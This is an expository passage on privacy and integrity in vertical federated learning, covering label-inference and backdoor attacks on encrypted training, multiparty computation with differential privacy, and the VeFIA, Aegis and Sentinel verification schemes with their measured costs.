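Repeated outputs can reveal more than a single one. In the encrypted protocol in *Exploring New Frontiers*, one device sends out model weights, encrypted so that the other devices can't read them. The others multiply the weights by their private data, and the first device decrypts the results. If another device holds the features 3 and 4, weights of 1 and 2 give 11, and weights of 2 and 1 give 10. The first device has the key and knows the weights, so the encryption doesn't stop it from solving the two equations for both features.

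### Labels in an averaged gradient

In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied a system that encrypts each sample's embeddings and gradients. A trusted third party holds the key. Each passive party calculates the update to its bottom model under encryption, hides it with a random mask, has the third party decrypt it and then removes the mask. The passive party therefore sees only an average over the whole batch.

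That average can still reveal the labels. For the last layer of the bottom model, it has the form

$$Q = UA$$

where $A$ contains numbers that the passive party computed itself and $U$ contains the unknown gradient for each sample. If the layer has $M$ inputs, each class gives $M$ equations with one unknown per sample. The attacker can solve them exactly if the batch has no more than $M$ samples and the samples' inputs are linearly independent. Yu and colleagues describe a similar limit for logistic regression, where the batch must not be larger than the attacker's number of features.

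For larger batches, Liu and colleagues guessed the labels and the other party's outputs, then adjusted both until they reproduced the average. The attack needed no labelled samples.

| Batch size | Labels recovered, CIFAR-10 | Labels recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

The top model in these tests only added up the parties' outputs, the design in which gradients reveal labels most easily.

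Encryption also did not stop a passive party from changing gradients. In the earlier example, the gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) and the second class is correct. An attacker that has inferred the label can, without decrypting the gradient, subtract an encrypted 1 from the first entry and add an encrypted 1 to the second. The result is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which trains the attacker's bottom model as if the first class were correct. A simpler version of the attack, which reuses the encrypted gradient of a known target-class sample, planted backdoors with success rates above 90% in some tests.

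### The cost of calculating on encrypted values

In *The OARF Benchmark Suite* (2020), homomorphic encryption cut the speed of a split film-recommendation network from about 19,500 samples a second to about 0.61. Each encrypted batch took 206 seconds, so one pass through the data's 7,834 batches would have taken almost 19 days.

Later systems are faster. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning*, reduced the extra computation by up to 40.66% and the extra traffic by up to 65.26%. Even with those savings, a system like the one in OARF would be far too slow.

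Hybrid schemes let weak devices encrypt data with a fast conventional cipher. The server then converts the encrypted data into a form it can calculate with. *HHEML* (2025) tested this on edge hardware with an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Moving the cipher to the FPGA cut the device's processing time from 356 to 6.5 milliseconds but left the server's work unchanged. The test covered private predictions in general, not vertical federated learning.

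In a test of horizontal federated learning, *Federated Learning: An approach with Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that standard homomorphic encryption required each client to upload over 2,000 times as much data as a hybrid scheme did. However, the hybrid scheme made the server's aggregation much slower.

### Training across three servers

In April 2026, Jin and colleagues published a protocol that avoids much of this overhead by using multiparty computation only for the top model. Each party computes its embeddings normally and splits them into shares for three servers. The label holder splits its labels the same way. The servers then train the top model without any single server seeing an embedding, a label or a gradient.

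The protocol assumes that at most one server is corrupt and that this server still follows the rules. Any two servers that colluded could read everything. The feature holders must also follow the rules, although they may try to learn what they can from the data they see. Jin and colleagues argue that companies that cheated would risk legal trouble and damage to their reputation. They add that stronger building blocks could protect the calculation against a malicious server. These would not stop a feature holder from submitting false data.

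To limit what the trained model reveals, the servers clip each sample's gradient and add noise that satisfies differential privacy. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of results $S$, a training method $\mathcal{A}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\epsilon = 1$, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

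Jin and colleagues tested three versions on CIFAR-10 with two parties, each holding part of every image. The bottom models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. Time and traffic are for one batch of 128 samples.

| Version | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 1$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 8$ | Time, local network | Time, wide-area network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bottom models, secret shuffling | 69.4% | 73.7% | 14.9 s | 83.9 s | 474 MB |
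| Fixed bottom models, correlated noise | 69.3% | 71.2% | 14.6 s | 82.6 s | 454 MB |
| Bottom models also learn, correlated noise | 69.6% | 71.5% | 132.8 s | 686.6 s | 6,221 MB |

Training without protection reached 90.0%. Part of the gap probably comes from keeping the bottom models fixed, since the unprotected system trained them too. Bottom models trained on CIFAR-100, whose images are more like the test data, gave 77% to 81% at $\epsilon = 1$.

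Adding the noise inside the joint calculation worked far better than having each party add noise to its own embeddings. After 100 passes at $\epsilon = 8$, the protocol's first version reached 72.9%, compared with 24.0% when the parties added noise themselves.

At the speeds in the table, one pass through 50,000 samples would take about nine hours over the wide-area network with fixed bottom models, and about three days if the bottom models are also trained. These figures exclude the time the servers spend preparing random values in advance. Jin and colleagues ran the joint calculation on a single MacBook Pro with a simulated network, so they did not measure performance on edge hardware. With fixed bottom models, an edge node uploads each embedding only once and receives no gradients that it could use to infer labels or compute a trigger.

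In the version that trains bottom models, the servers return one noisy gradient for the whole batch. Each party then estimates the individual gradients by solving equations similar to those in the 2021 label attack. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can add to an attacker's knowledge, and this limit is loose at $\epsilon = 8$. That is a weaker guarantee than the claim by Jin and colleagues that differential privacy prevents label recovery here.

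### Encrypted values are hard to screen

If the platform in the first example submits 9 instead of 5, the servers will correctly calculate a total of 16. A backdoor trigger passes through in the same way, because the servers do exactly the calculation they agreed on.

Secrecy can also disable other defences. A server that sees only random-looking shares cannot check for unusually large embeddings, compare one party's embedding with another's or repair a suspicious one. The servers could run these checks as another joint calculation, but that would add to an already high overhead, and the April 2026 protocol includes none of them.

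The noise added for differential privacy offers some protection against poisoning, but that protection is strongest when an attacker changes a single record, and a backdoor attacker can change hundreds. DP-SGD, which works similarly, failed to stop the VILLAIN backdoor attack in the VFLIP tests.

### Checking a sample of predictions

A party may also behave honestly during training and attack only at prediction time. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack that adds fixed changes to a passive party's features and bottom model. The attack lowered accuracy by 34.5 percentage points on average across four datasets. Three existing defences, including VFLIP, caught only about 29% of the altered predictions, though VFLIP's voting is of limited use with just two parties.

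The VeFIA defence relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor where the computer's owner cannot read or change the programs or data. The processor can use remote attestation to prove to another party which program the enclave is running.

1. Before the parties match their records, the enclave on the passive party's computer stores a hash of that party's data.
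2. After training, the active party tests the model's accuracy through the enclave, which then stores a hash of the model.
3. At prediction time, the passive party computes all its embeddings on its normal, faster hardware.
4. The active party secretly sends the enclave a random selection of the sample IDs.
5. The enclave checks both hashes and runs the first layers of the bottom model for those samples. An outside coordinator runs the remaining layers.
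6. The active party compares these results with the ones it received in the normal way. A mismatch means that someone has tampered with the computation.

If the passive party alters $T$ of $N$ predictions and the active party audits $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N - T}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If 100 of 10,000 predictions are audited at random, the audits have about a 99.4% chance of catching an attacker who alters 500 predictions, but only a 1% chance of catching one who alters a single prediction. Random audits therefore work well against large-scale sabotage but poorly against a lending platform that wants to get one particular applicant approved.

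The next table shows what share of predictions an attacker would have to alter for VeFIA to catch it with 99.99% probability.

| Dataset | Predictions | Share audited | Altered share, from the formula | Altered share, in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
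| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

Huang and colleagues highlight the average of the last column, 5.4%. But the formula is exact for random audits, so the lower values in the tests are probably due to chance. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a detection probability of about 99.8% at 11.2%, not 99.99%. The formula's average is 7.0%, and both averages hide the huge difference between tabular data and images. Image models run slowly in the enclave, which leaves time for very few audits.

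VeFIA chooses the number of audits so that they finish at about the same time as the normal predictions. The two times differed by 0.56% on average, so the audits add little delay, but they still require extra work from the enclave and coordinator. The coordinator also receives partly processed private data, so the passive party trains its model to reveal less in this data, which lowered accuracy by 0.51 percentage points.

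The tests ran on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and a graphics card, so they do not show how well a small edge device would perform. The threat model excludes collusion between the coordinator and the passive party, as well as side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as power use or timing.

The stored hash proves that data has not changed since the enclave first received it. Huang and colleagues argue that data falsified before then would make the trained model less accurate, and the active party would refuse to use it. However, backdoors often leave accuracy almost unchanged. New sensor readings have no earlier hash to match, so the enclave would have to receive them directly from the sensor, and even then it could not check whether they were accurate.

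### Aegis and the replay of whole jobs

An earlier system, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Aegis* (2021), checked training by recording the parties' messages at a gateway they could not access. It was built for FATE, an open-source federated learning platform.

Aegis's quick check compared the order of messages with a finite state machine, which lists the permitted states and the events that lead from one to the next. It also checked properties such as the size and type of the data. This took 0.43 to 0.65 seconds, while the two training jobs took about two minutes each. A more thorough check reran the job with the stored data, code, keys and random seeds, then compared the results. According to the paper, it took up to 84% of the original job's time. These tests used a Xeon server, not edge devices.

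An exact replay can expose a party that changed its messages or model during training, but it requires great trust in the verifier. Aegis gave the verification department access to every secret key and stored training data for the replay, so the department could read what the encryption was supposed to hide.

Zhang and colleagues report that Aegis detects 95% of threat models. This figure counts kinds of attack in a security analysis and is not a measured rate of attacks caught. They call the system only partially secure against poisoning, because a party that uses false data from the start will produce the same false result in the replay.

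### What would show that a reading is true

Secrecy, correct computation and true input are separate guarantees, and a system can have the first two without the third.

| Guarantee | Possible source | What a dishonest sensor owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation | Encrypt a false reading or a trigger |
| Correct computation | Enclaves, replay or device attestation | Run the right model on a false reading |
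| True input | Independent measurements of the same event | Falsify enough of the measurements together |

Device attestation can at least show that hackers have not replaced a device's software. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that records which steps a training program takes and how it uses its data, weights and gradients. A protected part of the processor signs the record and a new number from the server, so the device cannot reuse an old report.

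Sentinel was tested on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, which are closer to real edge hardware than the machines used for VeFIA or Aegis. The table shows the resources needed for one pass through 256 samples.

| Model and data | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Extra memory | Report size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 4.4 MB | 119 KB |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 1.8 MB | 16 KB |
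| Text network, film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 3.0 MB | 10 KB |

Across all tests, running time rose by 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a report. Sentinel reduced the success rate of the targeted attacks to zero, but those attacks all interfered with the training software.

The tests used horizontal learning, in which a device sends an update after several passes through its own data. A vertical system exchanges values for every batch and again for every prediction, so it might need many more reports. Sentinel also does not directly protect against physical attacks on a sensor. If someone warmed a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, the device would still produce a correctly signed report of a false temperature.

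Sensors that measure the same thing could expose such a reading if one attacker cannot reach them all. CoPur uses this kind of overlap to correct errors, but it has to read the embeddings. Multiparty computation could in principle compare readings and reveal only whether they agree. Jin and colleagues include secure comparison among their building blocks but did not test it for this purpose.

Companies' records often have no such second source. If only the lending platform knows how much an applicant spends on phone calls, the evaluation agency would need outside evidence, such as phone bills from a random sample of applicants.
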